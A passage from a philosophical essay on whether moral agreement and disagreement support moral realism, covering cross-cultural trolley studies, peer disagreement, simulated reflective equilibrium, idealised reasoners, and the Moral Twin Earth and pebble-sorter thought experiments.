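The shared order could still be evidence that pushing the man is harder to justify than turning the trolley. But Bago and colleagues also found that people in every cultural region objected more to a killing that required the agent's own muscular force. Many people think on reflection that it makes no moral difference whether the killer uses a pole or a trapdoor. If they are right, people all over the world make the same mistake, and the shared order is partly a result of it. If muscular force does matter, the same finding is evidence that people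 everywhere can recognise that it does.

Awad and colleagues suggest that the order comes from basic mental processes rather than cultural norms. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that they have no evidence for this. The sample can't settle the matter, because it consists of people who chose to visit the same website. Of those who answered questions about themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college, so they may have had more in common with each other than with older people in their own countries.

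Evidence suggests that social pressures also influence the verdicts. In countries where it is hard to form new relationships, people were less willing to sacrifice anyone. The correlation between how easily people form relationships and their willingness to sacrifice someone was 0.67 for the switch, 0.56 for the loop and 0.64 for the footbridge. Earlier research in Western countries found that people who endorse such sacrifices seem less trustworthy to others. Awad and colleagues suggest that where friends are hard to replace, people avoid opinions that might alienate their friends. A correlation between countries can't establish this, but if it is true, some of the agreement against pushing comes from people's concern for their reputations.

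Agreement among people whom a popular website doesn't reach would be better evidence, but few studies have included them. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of sacrificing one person to save five among a population of small-scale farmers in Nicaragua. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study in the remote Yalimo valley in Papua, which found a weaker preference for such sacrifices there than in Canada. So these communities don't share a verdict that could be compared with everyone else's. They also share our evolutionary history, as any sample of humans would.

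### The argument from disagreement

Many philosophers have been more impressed by how much people disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) traces the argument from disagreement back to Sextus Empiricus, an ancient Greek sceptic, who concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature because people disagree about what is bad. As it stands, this doesn't follow, since people also disagree about what causes diseases, and diseases still have causes.

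The error theorist J. L. Mackie gave a more careful version in *Ethics* (1977):

1. Moral codes differ greatly between societies, periods and social classes.
2. A realist has to say that most of these people perceived moral facts, but perceived them badly.
3. A simpler explanation is that people's codes reflect the way they live. People approve of monogamy because they live in a monogamous society, and not the other way round.
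4. So there are probably no objective values.

Mackie knew that scientists disagree too, but he thought they did so because they drew speculative conclusions from inadequate evidence, and he doubted that anyone came to favour monogamy in that way. His argument is strongest for customs like marriage and less convincing for the judgement that gratuitous cruelty is wrong, which people with very different ways of life accept.

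The usual realist reply is that most moral disagreements would disappear if people knew more and reasoned better. Some are about facts, as with the anglers who disagree about whether fish feel pain. Others come from self-interest or partiality, as when a landlord and a tenant disagree about a fair rent. Hassan calls a disagreement fundamental if it would persist among people who were rational, open to new evidence and fully informed about the non-moral facts. He adds that a few such disagreements would not harm realism. It could survive, for example, a permanent dispute about whether to give 20% or 30% of one's salary to charity.

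In 2008, John Doris and Alexandra Plakias tested this reply on particular disagreements. Their main example comes from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, who found that white men in the American South were more likely than northerners to approve of violence in response to an insult. In one study, employers received a letter from a job applicant who admitted killing a man in a fight over his honour. Southern employers tended to reply more sympathetically than northern ones. Nisbett and Cohen traced the attitude to herding. Animals are easy to steal, so herders needed a reputation for hitting back.

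Doris and Plakias argued that none of the usual explanations accounts for this difference. Both groups know what an insult is, and there is no obvious reason to think southerners reason worse or have more to gain. A realist can reply that southerners may believe that ignoring an insult invites worse treatment. This factual belief, which may be true where they live, would explain part of the disagreement. But an employer in another state has nothing to fear from the man who insulted the applicant, and still has to decide how bad the killing was.

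*What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* rejects the herding explanation and argues that honour is a system of norms that regulates competition for prestige. If so, the disagreement is deeper, because people who care about honour aren't just using different means to protect themselves and their property. But the paper denies that the disagreement supports antirealism. It argues that principles of honour are plausible in some contexts, which suggests that there is more than one genuine set of moral norms. That would resolve the dispute if the sets applied to different cases, but it doesn't help when two employers apply different sets to the same letter.

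Doris and Plakias also cite a study in which Americans and Chinese people considered a case like the one in which a judge frames an innocent person to prevent a riot. The Americans were more likely to condemn the authorities, while the Chinese participants were more likely to blame the potential rioters. Realists can say that loyalty to a group, or deference to its leaders, biased some of the answers. They may be right, but they need evidence of the bias besides the disagreement itself. Otherwise they could explain away any disagreement, and no one could test the claim that careful people would agree.

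Another realist reply comes from the philosophy of language. People disagree only if they mean the same thing by their words, and Dogramaci (2021) argues that if some leading theories of what gives thoughts their content are right, moral disagreement can't support scepticism.

The evidence from honour cultures does not refute realism, because the respondents were ordinary people who had answered a question once, not ideally rational people who had finished thinking. But it does make it harder to defend the form of realism according to which any sensible person who knows the facts will see what is right.

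### Meeting an equally careful person who disagrees

Most inquirers will never meet an ideally rational person, but they will meet people who are as careful as they are and still disagree with them. Suppose Maya and Tom have both thought hard about the switch case. They know the same facts and neither has anything to gain, but Maya thinks the bystander is allowed to turn the trolley and Tom thinks he isn't.

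The philosopher David Christensen compares this kind of situation to splitting a restaurant bill. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each person's share in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. They should both become much less confident and check the sum.

Suppose, again only as an illustration, that Maya and Tom each get questions of this kind right 80% of the time, and that we had no idea of the answer before hearing from them. Maya's verdict alone would make it 80% likely that the bystander may turn the trolley. Tom's opposite verdict would bring that probability back to 50%, or to 73% if he were right only 60% of the time. Now suppose that Tom is right 80% of the time and that two equally reliable people agree with him. If their errors were unrelated to his and to each other's, the probability would fall to about 6%. If they had learned their ethics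 from Tom and always gave his answer, it would stay at 50%.

Agreement is weaker evidence when people share a background, but their disagreement is no less troubling. If Maya and Tom had the same teacher, their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right. But when they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, and if they are equally reliable, it is as likely to be Maya as Tom. Sidgwick similarly thought that if we have no more reason to suspect an error in the other person's mind than in our own, comparing the two judgements should leave us neutral for the time being.

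Thomas Kelly objects that this ignores the quality of the arguments. If Maya has reasoned well and Tom has made a subtle mistake, she has better grounds for her belief than he has for his, and his disagreement is only part of the evidence. That is true, but Tom can say the same about himself. Maya can benefit from Kelly's point only by rechecking the arguments and finding the mistake.

It is also hard to decide who counts as equally reliable. With the restaurant bill, the friends can remember how often each of them has been right, but Maya can judge Tom's record in ethics only by her own moral views. If she judges him by the view they disagree about, she can dismiss anybody who disagrees with her. She can avoid this by looking at other questions, where Tom may have noticed considerations that she had missed and later accepted. Adam Elga points out that this is harder when two people disagree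 about nearly everything, because they have little common ground for recognising each other as good judges. So Maya doesn't have to treat the random killer as her equal.

Maya should therefore start by asking Tom for his reasons. They may disagree about a fact, or have seen the trolley cases in a different order, which affects verdicts on the switch. If they find no such difference, and she has good grounds for thinking him as reliable as she is, she should give up most of her confidence in her verdict on the switch. She needn't lose confidence in the judgements they share, such as that five deaths are terrible.

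This advice assumes that the same answer is right for both of them. If Street's constructivism is correct, that may not be so, and Tom's disagreement would then matter to Maya only as a sign that she might have misjudged what follows from her own values.

Being neutral also doesn't settle what to do. A bystander who thinks turning the trolley is as likely to be right as wrong still has to choose before it reaches the five people, and leaving the switch alone is one of the choices.

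## Whether reflection brings different reasoners together

Maya and Tom disagree about the switch, but they might come to agree if they kept reasoning well for as long as they liked. Many moral realists expect that careful people in general would agree if they reasoned this way, and some antirealists define moral truth as whatever such people would conclude. Nobody can test this on human beings, but philosophers have simulated simplified versions of the process on computers.

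### Simulated reasoners

Freivogel used the formal model of reflective equilibrium, in which an inquirer keeps adjusting a theory and a set of commitments to raise a score. He generated 13,000 random sets of logical relations among seven sentences and, for each set, ran the model for two inquirers with different random commitments. Of the 26,000 runs, 13,621 reached a full equilibrium, the best kind of result the model allows.

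Some inquirers could reach more than one result, because the model picks at random between equally good adjustments, and the choice can affect everything that follows. Of the successful runs, 10,440 had only one possible result. In the other 23%, an inquirer could start twice from the same commitments, make no mistake either time, and end with different views.

Inquirers who started from different commitments agreed much less often. In 2,444 pairs, each inquirer had only one possible result, and the two results matched in 648 of those pairs (27%). That is probably better than chance, because a typical example in Freivogel's other simulations had 22 possible results, and two inquirers who picked from 22 equally likely results would match about 5% of the time.

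Freivogel also counted the pairs whose views were compatible, meaning that someone could accept both sets of commitments without contradiction. The share rose from 7% before reflection to 31% after. Some of this rise is automatic, because random starting sets can contradict themselves, which makes them incompatible with every other set, whereas a full equilibrium never contradicts itself. Reflection also made 17% of the initially compatible pairs incompatible, because any theory that fitted both inquirers' judgements was unattractively complicated and each inquirer chose a simpler one.

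The results also depend on how much weight the inquirers give to the model's three goals:

| Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Pairs with the same result | Compatible before | Compatible after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 34% | 18% | 57% |
| 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 27% | 7% | 31% |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 31% | 5% | 31% |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 24% | 13% | 30% |
| 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 15% | 13% | 23% |

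Freivogel thinks systematicity produces much of the agreement, because inquirers who want a few principles with wide scope have fewer theories to choose from. He seems to be right, although loyalty to different starting points keeps inquirers apart. In every simulation, both members of a pair used the same weights. Maya and Tom might use different ones, and the trolley example showed that changing the weights alone can reverse a verdict about the switch.

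Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, modelled people who consider one case at a time, as philosophers do when somebody thinks up a new example. Each case is a list of yes-or-no features. A rule consists of a central case and a tolerance, which sets how similar another case must be to the central one for the rule to cover it.

Suppose Maya and Tom share a rule about which promises are binding. Their central case is a promise made in writing, freely and without witnesses, that another person has relied on. A promise is binding if it matches this one in at least three of these four respects. They then hear about a spoken promise, made freely in front of witnesses, that another person has relied on. It differs from the central case in two respects, so the rule implies that it isn't binding, but both feel strongly that it is.

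Maya changes her central case to a promise with witnesses, and Tom changes his to a spoken promise. Each makes only one change, and both rules now give the answer they wanted. The next case is a spoken promise, made freely and without witnesses, that nobody has relied on. It differs from Tom's central case in one respect and from Maya's in three, so Tom says it is binding and Maya says it isn't. They disagree even though they started with the same rule, had the same intuition about the same case, and reasoned equally well.

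In the simulations, each case had five features, which allows 128 rules besides the trivial ones that cover everything or nothing. Two people who each picked a rule at random would match less than 1% of the time. Ten reasoners worked separately, and when an intuition conflicted with the rule, they could ignore the intuition, put the case off, change the tolerance or change the central case. If they started with different rules, they reached nearly ten different equilibria on average.

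A shared starting rule reduced this number, but the reasoners often diverged anyway. They also diverged more when they had intuitions about more of the cases, because in this model each intuition that conflicts with a rule gives them another chance to respond differently. In science, by contrast, more observations usually help settle a dispute. The reasoners came close to agreement only when they shared nearly everything, including which features they treated as most important and the order in which they considered the cases.

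In one version of the model, which is closer to what a realist has in mind, Baumgaertner and Lassiter arranged the intuitions so that a certain feature was present in every case that seemed acceptable and absent from every case that seemed unacceptable. This made agreement more likely, but only when the reasoners had intuitions about no more than roughly a tenth of the cases.

A realist can fairly object that the reasoners never talk to each other and can't revisit a case once they have classified it, so an early mistake is permanent. Baumgaertner and Lassiter chose these rules partly to make sure that each reasoner would reach an equilibrium, and they expect that reasoners who shared information would agree more often. They mention courts, where judges try to follow earlier decisions, but precedent produces agreement even if the first judge was wrong.

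We can't infer from either model how far human beings would agree about ethics. People's moral judgements are not random, and nearly everyone starts out opposed to gratuitous cruelty. The models are also tiny. Their seven sentences allow 2,187 sets of commitments, but Freivogel mentions a real application of reflective equilibrium with more than a hundred sentences, which would allow at least 3¹⁰⁰ (about 5 × 10⁴⁷).

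The simulations show that people can follow the method correctly and still disagree, and that agreement can increase even when there is nothing to discover. Freivogel's sentences were not about anything, so his inquirers could not have converged by discovering a truth. Their views became more alike because they worked with the same logical relations and preferred the same kinds of theories.

### When people share the evidence

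Probability theory offers a more hopeful picture. Suppose Maya thinks a moral claim is 90% likely to be true and Tom thinks it is 10% likely. They then learn of five findings that bear on it. The *likelihood ratio* of a finding is how many times more probable the finding would be if the claim were true than if it were false. To update a probability, we turn it into odds and multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio:

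odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

If each finding has a ratio of 3, and the findings are independent once we know whether the claim is true, the five together multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243. Tom's odds go from 9 to 1 against the claim to 27 to 1 in favour, a probability of 27/28. The table shows this result and what happens if he interprets the findings differently.

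| | Before | Likelihood ratio of each finding | After five findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 0.9 | 3 | 0.9995 |
| Tom, if he agrees with Maya about what the findings support | 0.1 | 3 | 0.96 |
| Tom, if he thinks they are irrelevant | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Tom, if he thinks they count against the claim | 0.1 | 1/3 | 0.0005 |

People's initial beliefs matter surprisingly little if they agree about what the evidence supports. Even someone who gave a claim one chance in a million would think it more likely true than false after 13 independent findings, if each finding was three times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. But if people disagree about what the evidence supports, learning more can widen their disagreement, even if no one makes an arithmetic mistake.

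Moral evidence often causes this second kind of disagreement. Take the finding that people all over the world object more to a killing that requires the agent's own muscular force. Maya believes that people can generally recognise moral differences, so she treats the finding as evidence that such killings are worse. Tom thinks evolution would have given us the same reaction whether or not such killings are worse, so for him the ratio is 1. To settle this, they would have to agree on how reliable moral intuition is, which is what many of their other disagreements are about.

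A realist could say that each finding has a correct likelihood ratio, and that an ideal reasoner would know it. If so, ideal reasoners with enough evidence would nearly always agree. But their agreement would then come mostly from how "ideal" is defined, because Maya and Tom could both have all the facts and perfect logic and still not both count as ideal until one of them changed their mind about what the facts support.

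### What ideal reasoners would want

Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that fully rational people would agree in what they want. On his account, I have a reason to do something if a fully rational version of me would want me to do it. Being fully rational requires true beliefs, all the relevant information and a coherent set of desires. He also held that reasons are not relative to particular people, so a claim about reasons is true only if *all* fully rational people would want the same thing done in the same circumstances. He called this a form of realism, although it makes moral truth depend on what fully rational people would want.

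Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, quotes Smith as saying that we can have some confidence in "a convergence in our desires under conditions of full rationality". If fully rational people would want different things, then on Smith's account no claim about what anyone has reason to do is true, and he would have to become an error theorist.

Sobel thinks Smith has not adequately justified either the claim that reasons require convergence or the claim that we should expect it. Richard Joyce objects to the second claim. To work out what my fully rational self would want, we start from what I want now and correct it. Other people start from different desires, and Joyce thinks these are too varied for the corrections to lead everyone to want the same things.

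Street's Caligula, who values torture above everything and has no false beliefs or conflicting desires, shows how hard it is to answer Joyce. Smith could say that a desire to torture would not fit into the most unified and coherent set of desires, but an unpleasant set of desires can be very unified, as the random killer's perfect score in the formal model showed. To exclude Caligula, Smith would need to show that rationality requires some concern for other people. That may be true, but it is close to what a sceptic about morality denies, so Smith can't simply include it in the definition.

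Lenman, in *Michael Smith and the Daleks*, rejects the claim that morality needs convergence. He argues that our moral commitments can survive even if we can justify them only from within our own outlook, and that they don't presuppose that every rational agent must come to accept them. On a view like Lenman's, we can wholeheartedly oppose the Daleks, the murderous aliens of the television series *Doctor Who*, without believing that a fully rational Dalek would take our side. This will satisfy a constructivist such as Street, but not someone who wants to say that the Daleks are missing something. Smith, looking back on his book, admitted some mistakes but still thought that the solution lay in a theory of the same general kind.

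Derek Parfit also expected agreement, but he did not think agreement makes moral claims true. In *On What Matters* (2011), he claimed that nearly everyone would have similar enough moral beliefs if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments, and were free from distorting influences. Parfit, a non-naturalist, accepted that if people would disagree deeply even in these conditions, it would be hard to maintain that we can recognise moral truths. He therefore spent much of the book trying to show that the best versions of three rival theories support the same principles.

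Applying the condition about distorting influences can require a moral judgement. A mother's love for her children might distort her judgement about what she owes to strangers, or it might help her see what parents owe their children.

### Choosing how to idealise

Joe Carlsmith doubts that idealisation yields a single answer even for one person. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), he considers the view that what is valuable for someone depends on what an idealised version of them would want. We could idealise a person in many ways, such as by giving them all the facts at once or over a thousand years, making them more intelligent or only better informed, or letting them live through some experiences and not others. If these versions would want different things, we need a way to choose between them, and we can't ask the idealised person without first choosing which version to ask.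 Carlsmith suspects that at some point we have to decide what to value, since there may be no further fact to discover.

The order in which people consider things can affect what they conclude. For example, philosophers who judge the push case before the switch case tend to think worse of turning the trolley than those who judge the switch case first. An idealised Maya might remember every case and correct for this. But she would also have read thousands of books, and which of them changed her mind could depend on which she read first.

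The online essay *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* points out that one series of arguments may convince everyone and lead them all to the same view, while other series that people would find just as acceptable may lead them to different views. If both kinds exist, people could converge, but good reasoning would not guarantee it. Smith and Parfit need the stronger claim that good reasoning would make people converge.

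Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, extends these doubts to whole societies. They ask whether, under good conditions, most people would come to hold the correct view of what makes the future good and would want to act on it. They argue that this is unlikely whether or not realism is true:

1. If realism is true, the correct view does not depend on what people want. It would probably strike most of them as strange or even alien.
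2. People might then learn the correct view without caring about it. If moral beliefs always motivate those who hold them, people might prefer not to learn it.
3. If realism is false, suppose that what is good depends on what each person would prefer after reflection. People will then agree only if reflection leads them all to the same preferences.
4. An objectively correct way of reflecting would ensure this, but anyone who doubts that there are objective moral truths has much the same grounds for doubting that there is one.
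5. If people instead reflect in whatever way they prefer, they face so many choices that they are unlikely to end up with the same view.
6. So in neither case should we expect most people to hold the correct view and act on it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse call the choices in the fifth step "free parameters". People have to decide how much weight to give their first intuitions, which arguments to find persuasive, and how far to let reflection take them from their present views. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which kinds of brain produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including some no human has ever had.

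The first two steps are mainly about motivation. They are compatible with people discovering moral truths, because someone can learn what is right and still ignore it. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves think that people are more likely to reach the same moral beliefs if realism is true.

The steps about antirealism are stronger, but they depend on a very demanding standard of agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so if two people differ slightly about what is valuable, the future each prefers would lose most of that value by the other's standard. Much less agreement would settle whether pointless suffering is bad, or even whether to push the man off the footbridge. For example, two people can disagree about the best possible experience and both be sure that burning a cat alive is wrong.

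MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the common view that, after enough reflection, humans would agree with each other but aliens would not agree with us. They find it implausible because what humans have in common is too vague to lead us all to the same precise view. They think it more likely either that hardly anyone would agree or that something would lead even very different beings to the same view. The arguments for the correct view might be much stronger than the arguments for any other, or good experiences might incline whoever has them to believe that they are good, much as Sinhababu and Hewitt suppose. The common view is still plausible if we ask only for rough agreement. For example, shared human feelings could lead all of us to think that parents should care for their children, without leading an alien to think so.

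### The spread of liberal values

Smith had some evidence for his optimism. According to Hassan, he argued that moral debate has tended to end in agreement in the past, which gives us reason to expect that it will do so in future. Michael Huemer, who thinks that we may trust appearances until we have evidence against them, developed a fuller argument of this kind in 2016:

1. Over the past few centuries, societies all over the world have moved towards liberal values. Most have rejected slavery, wars of conquest and the subordination of women, and many have adopted democracy.
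2. These changes happened much too quickly for genetic evolution to explain them.
3. They happened in so many cultures, and on so many issues, that it would be a strange coincidence if they had no common cause.
4. The best explanation is that liberal values are correct and that people have gradually become better at recognising this.

The argument is a good reply to the view that moral opinion merely drifts. Realists can also use it against debunkers, by pointing to judgements that have moved away from attitudes selection would favour, such as the preference for one's own group. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that there has been a trend. They report that, in the World Values Survey, people in industrialising countries tend to become less traditional and to value self-expression more. Most undemocratic governments now pretend to be democratic, which would have seemed bizarre two hundred years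 ago.

But they think the trend is weak evidence that people are approaching the truth. We learned our values from the societies that the trend produced, so it looks like progress to us. Someone who grew up after a long trend towards authoritarian values would probably call that progress too.

There are also other candidates for Huemer's common cause. Liberal values may have spread because industrial economies favoured liberal societies and made them rich. Countries that trade with each other have an incentive to adopt similar values. The trend may also be a historical accident that would have gone differently if China had industrialised first or Germany had won the Second World War. Some of the agreement came from force. Britain put pressure on other countries to give up the slave trade, and the leader of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890, when the American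 government was putting intense pressure on the church. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, but that isn't good evidence that they reasoned their way to the truth.

These explanations don't exclude Huemer's. Many British opponents of slavery had nothing to gain from ending it, and they used arguments that people still find convincing. A country can also do the right thing under pressure and later come to see why it was right. To decide between the explanations, we would need cases where their predictions differ.

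MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that slaves, women and other oppressed groups helped to change public opinion by protesting, striking and arguing for themselves. They don't use this observation to test Huemer's view, but it can be used that way. If this pressure caused most of the change, we should expect less improvement where the victims can't organise, whereas if people have become better at recognising moral truths, we should expect improvement there too. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 it was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year. This looks like evidence against Huemer's view, at least to those who think that the suffering of chickens matters. He could answer that moral concern for animals has also grown, but that demand for cheap meat has so far outweighed it. Whether the record as a whole shows progress depends on which changes we count and how we weigh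 them, and we need a moral view to decide that.

Even steady progress so far would not show that people will end up agreeing. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to a walk. People who set off from the same place and walk ten metres in any direction are still close together, but after a hundred miles they may be far apart. Humanity has done little moral reflection compared with what ideal reasoners could do, so we may agree as much as we do only because we have reflected so little.

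### Whether agreement would show that there is a truth

*Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* points out that realists and antirealists could agree that everyone would converge after ideal reflection and still disagree about what this means. A realist could say that we had found the moral truth, while an antirealist could say that human beings had turned out to share the same underlying values. They could also agree that people would never converge, and the realist could still hold that one of their final views was correct.

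The essay concludes that the question of truth makes no practical difference, so we should set it aside and study whether people would converge. Some people go further and say that moral truth could only be agreement among ideal reasoners, because they can't understand how everybody could be wrong in the best possible conditions. Non-naturalists can reply that all the reasoners might share a bias that no amount of reflection would remove.

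Agreement can still be evidence for realism without proving it. Its strength as evidence depends on how much more likely agreement would be if realism were true than if it were false. For humans, the difference may be small, because our common history might lead us to agree even if there were no moral facts. Suppose, for illustration, that humans would have a 60% chance of converging if realism were true and a 50% chance if it were false. Someone who was 50% confident in realism and learned that humans would converge should then become only about 55% confident in it.

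The same discovery would be much stronger evidence for realism if the reasoners had no common history. Suppose they would have a 40% chance of converging if realism were true and a 5% chance if it were false. The first figure is not higher because some of them might lack the experience or ability to recognise moral facts. Agreement would then raise the undecided person's confidence in realism from 50% to about 89%, and failure to agree would lower it to about 39%.

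## Whether an alien's word for "right" would mean what ours does

An alien's agreement could be strong evidence for moral realism, but only if we understood what the alien was saying. Suppose it says that letting a stranger drown is *vel*. The alien agrees with most of us if *vel* means "wrong", but if the word just means "illegal", we have learned nothing about the alien's morality. We can't settle the translation by looking for a word that the alien applies to exactly the acts we call wrong, because then we could never find out that it disagreed with us.

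### Water and goodness

In 1988, the naturalist realist Richard Boyd proposed that "good" gets its meaning much as "water" does. People talked about water long before anyone had heard of H2O. They were still talking about H2O, because H2O was the stuff in their rivers and cups that led them to use the word as they did.

Hilary Putnam illustrated this view of "water" in 1975 by imagining Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ. The inhabitants call it "water". Putnam thought visitors from Earth would at first assume the word meant the same in both places. After testing the liquid, they would report that on Twin Earth "water" means XYZ. If a visitor then said the liquid wasn't water and a local said it was, they wouldn't be contradicting each other.

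*From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, by Horgan and Timmons (1996), quotes Boyd's general account of reference. Roughly, a word refers to a property if causal connections tend, over time, to make what people say using the word approximately true of that property. These connections can include reliable ways of recognising easy examples, roughly correct beliefs that people pass on, and deference to experts. Boyd says such a property *regulates* the word's use. David Brink, who held a similar view, suggested that the properties that regulate our use of moral words are those that help humans survive and flourish.

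One attraction of the account is that people with very different theories of goodness can still be talking about the same thing, just as physicists with rival theories of the electron can. A realist can then say that defenders of slavery were mistaken about what is right, not merely using the word "right" differently.

### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s, Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons adapted Putnam's story to test Boyd's proposal. The people of Moral Twin Earth speak a language that sounds like English and use "good" and "right" to judge actions, people and institutions. As Väyrynen explains in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, they use these words to reason about well-being, usually act on their judgements, and treat what is right as especially important when deciding what to do.

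The difference is in what regulates the words. On Earth, we are to suppose, people's use of "right" follows whatever produces the most happiness. On Moral Twin Earth, it follows a non-consequentialist property, such as being an act whose principle one could will everyone to follow. Neither population is careless or badly informed. Now an Earthling says that it is right to push the man off the footbridge, and a twin says that it isn't. Horgan and Timmons argue against Boyd as follows:

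1. On Boyd's proposal, a moral word refers to the natural property that regulates its use.
2. Different properties regulate "right" on the two planets.
3. So, on Boyd's proposal, "right" refers to different properties on the two planets.
4. The Earthling and the twin could then both be speaking the truth, like two people who say "the president is a crook" and "the president is not a crook" about different countries.
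5. But the Earthling and the twin seem to disagree about whether pushing the man is right.
6. So Boyd's proposal is probably wrong about moral words.

The fifth step is plausible because more information wouldn't end the dispute. The argument about water ends once both sides know the chemistry, but the Earthling and the twin could learn exactly which properties regulate their words and still argue about whether to push. In a later version of the story, Horgan and Timmons replace the twins with Martians. They think that humans and Martians who began to trade and live together would translate each other's moral words and have moral debates.

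The problem may also arise among humans. Putnam described a deep disagreement with a colleague about whether governments may spend money on welfare. Both he and the colleague, whom Horgan and Timmons identify as Robert Nozick, had thought about it for years. If different properties regulated their moral words, Boyd's proposal would imply that they were not really disagreeing.

Geoffrey Sayre-McCord (1997), in *Good on Twin Earth*, suggests that the comparison with water fails because we let scientists tell us what water is, but change our views about what is good when our moral theory changes. On this account, the kinds that regulate moral words are those that matter normatively rather than in scientific explanations. This could save realism, but humans and Martians may disagree about which kinds matter normatively.

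Väyrynen defends Boyd's original proposal, on which "good" refers to goodness only if its users start with roughly accurate beliefs about it and have methods that tend to improve those beliefs. If both populations meet this condition, their views should converge, so Boyd can agree that they mean the same thing. If they would never agree, even without bias or bad luck, then at least one of them is not learning about goodness, and Väyrynen doubts that we have a clear intuition that both are talking about it.

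Horgan and Timmons can answer that two populations who guide their lives by "right" still seem to disagree, however long they argue. Väyrynen's defence would also change what an alien's agreement could show. If an alien's word means the same as our "good" partly because we tend to reach the same conclusions, it is surprising that the alien has such a word, but not that it then agrees with us.

### The pebble-sorters

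The people of Moral Twin Earth are so like us that we easily hear them as disagreeing with us. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 story *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* describes a much stranger species that cares only about making correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. They think eating is justified only because it lets them sort pebbles.

The sorters can't say what makes a heap correct, but a reader may notice that the correct heaps all have a prime number of pebbles. A great leader once declared a heap of 91 (7 × 13) correct. Centuries later, educated sorters came to feel that it wasn't, and they scattered every heap of that size. Two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. The war ended when a philosopher displayed a heap of 19 beside a heap of 103 (19 × 103 = 1,957).

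Boyd's proposal sensibly implies that the sorters' word "correct" means "prime", because that property regulates their use of the word and their mistakes tend to disappear over time. Once we know this, we can accept everything they say about which heaps are correct. It would be silly to object that there is nothing morally wrong with a heap of 8.

The conflict appears when the sorters act. Suppose a sorter has 12 pebbles and could make a heap of 13 by pulling a stone out of a dam, which would flood a village. The sorter says it ought to take the stone, and we say it ought not to. "Ought" here translates the sorters' word for what to do, not their word for a correct heap. If the number of correct heaps also regulates their word for what to do, Boyd's proposal implies that we and the sorter may both be right.

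### Whether the word's role fixes its meaning

Ralph Wedgwood argues in *Conceptual role semantics for moral terms* (2001) that a moral word gets its meaning from its role in practical reasoning, and that this role also determines which property the word stands for, if any. If "right" has the same role on Earth and Moral Twin Earth, it refers to the same property in both places, so the Earthling and the twin really disagree. If the sorters' "ought" has the same role as ours, either they or we are mistaken about the dam.

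The word "and" shows how a word's role can fix its meaning. From "it is raining and it is cold" we may infer either half, and from the two halves we may infer the whole. Only one way of assigning truth to sentences with "and" makes all these inferences valid. It is harder to see how a role could fix the meaning of "ought". Someone who judges that they ought to do something is committed to doing it, but this rule doesn't determine which acts to choose. The sorter and we can both follow it even if the sorter takes the stone and we leave it alone.

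Schroeter and Schroeter (2003), in *A slim semantics for thin moral terms?*, object that Wedgwood "cannot get so much for so little". Wedgwood could say that the word stands for whatever makes a choice correct, but he would then have to show that the same standard of correct choice applies to humans and sorters, which a sceptic about realism will deny.

### Whether some properties attract words

Perhaps a word's meaning also depends on which properties are available for it to mean. Everything green that anyone has looked at so far is also "green if first seen before the year 3000, and blue otherwise", but nobody thinks this is what "green" means. One explanation, which philosophers call reference magnetism, is that greenness marks a more natural division between things and is therefore easier to refer to. Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson used this idea to answer Moral Twin Earth. If moral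 rightness is privileged in this way, both populations could be talking about it, even though at least one of them often misapplies the word.

The pebble-sorters are a problem for this answer. The division between prime and non-prime numbers is about as clear as any, and it fits their judgements about heaps perfectly. So if words tend to refer to natural divisions, the sorters' "ought" may well refer to something about prime heaps while ours refers to something else. Then we wouldn't really be disagreeing with them about the dam. A defender would have to show that "ought" tends more strongly to refer to moral rightness, even when used by creatures who have never cared about it.

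Matti Eklund raises a further objection in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), which Clarke-Doane (2026) discusses in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*. Two communities might apply their words for "tasty" to different foods. If one happens to like only foods that contain a certain chemical element, its word picks out the more natural property, but it would be absurd to conclude that this community has better taste. A property's naturalness may explain why a word refers to it, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to act on it.

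### Whether our intuitions are evidence

Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, thinks the other replies take the story too seriously. In Putnam's case, English speakers use their own word to say whether XYZ is water. In the Moral Twin Earth case, they have to judge whether a word in an imaginary language means the same as one of theirs, and being able to speak English doesn't make them good at this.

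Dowell supports this with facts about how children learn words. By the end of high school, the average child knows about 60,000 words and has learned many of them from a single encounter. A blind child may recognise water by its taste and feel, while a sighted child thinks of the sea, but both can use the word to get a drink. Children also learn moral words early. If competence with "wrong" included knowing which foreign words would share its meaning, small children would need the skills of a linguist translating an unknown language from scratch.

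This is a good reason not to treat our intuitions about the story as decisive, though Horgan and Timmons never claimed they were. They compare these intuitions to speakers' judgements about grammar, which linguists use as evidence even though speakers can be wrong. But Dowell can reply that judgements about grammar concern a language the speakers actually know.

Her argument removes some evidence against Boyd without showing that he is right. It also means we can't rely on our feeling about whether the sorter disagrees with us about the dam. Instead, we would need a theory of meaning that explains how people communicate, and evidence about how the sorters use their words.

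### Whether the disagreement is about facts

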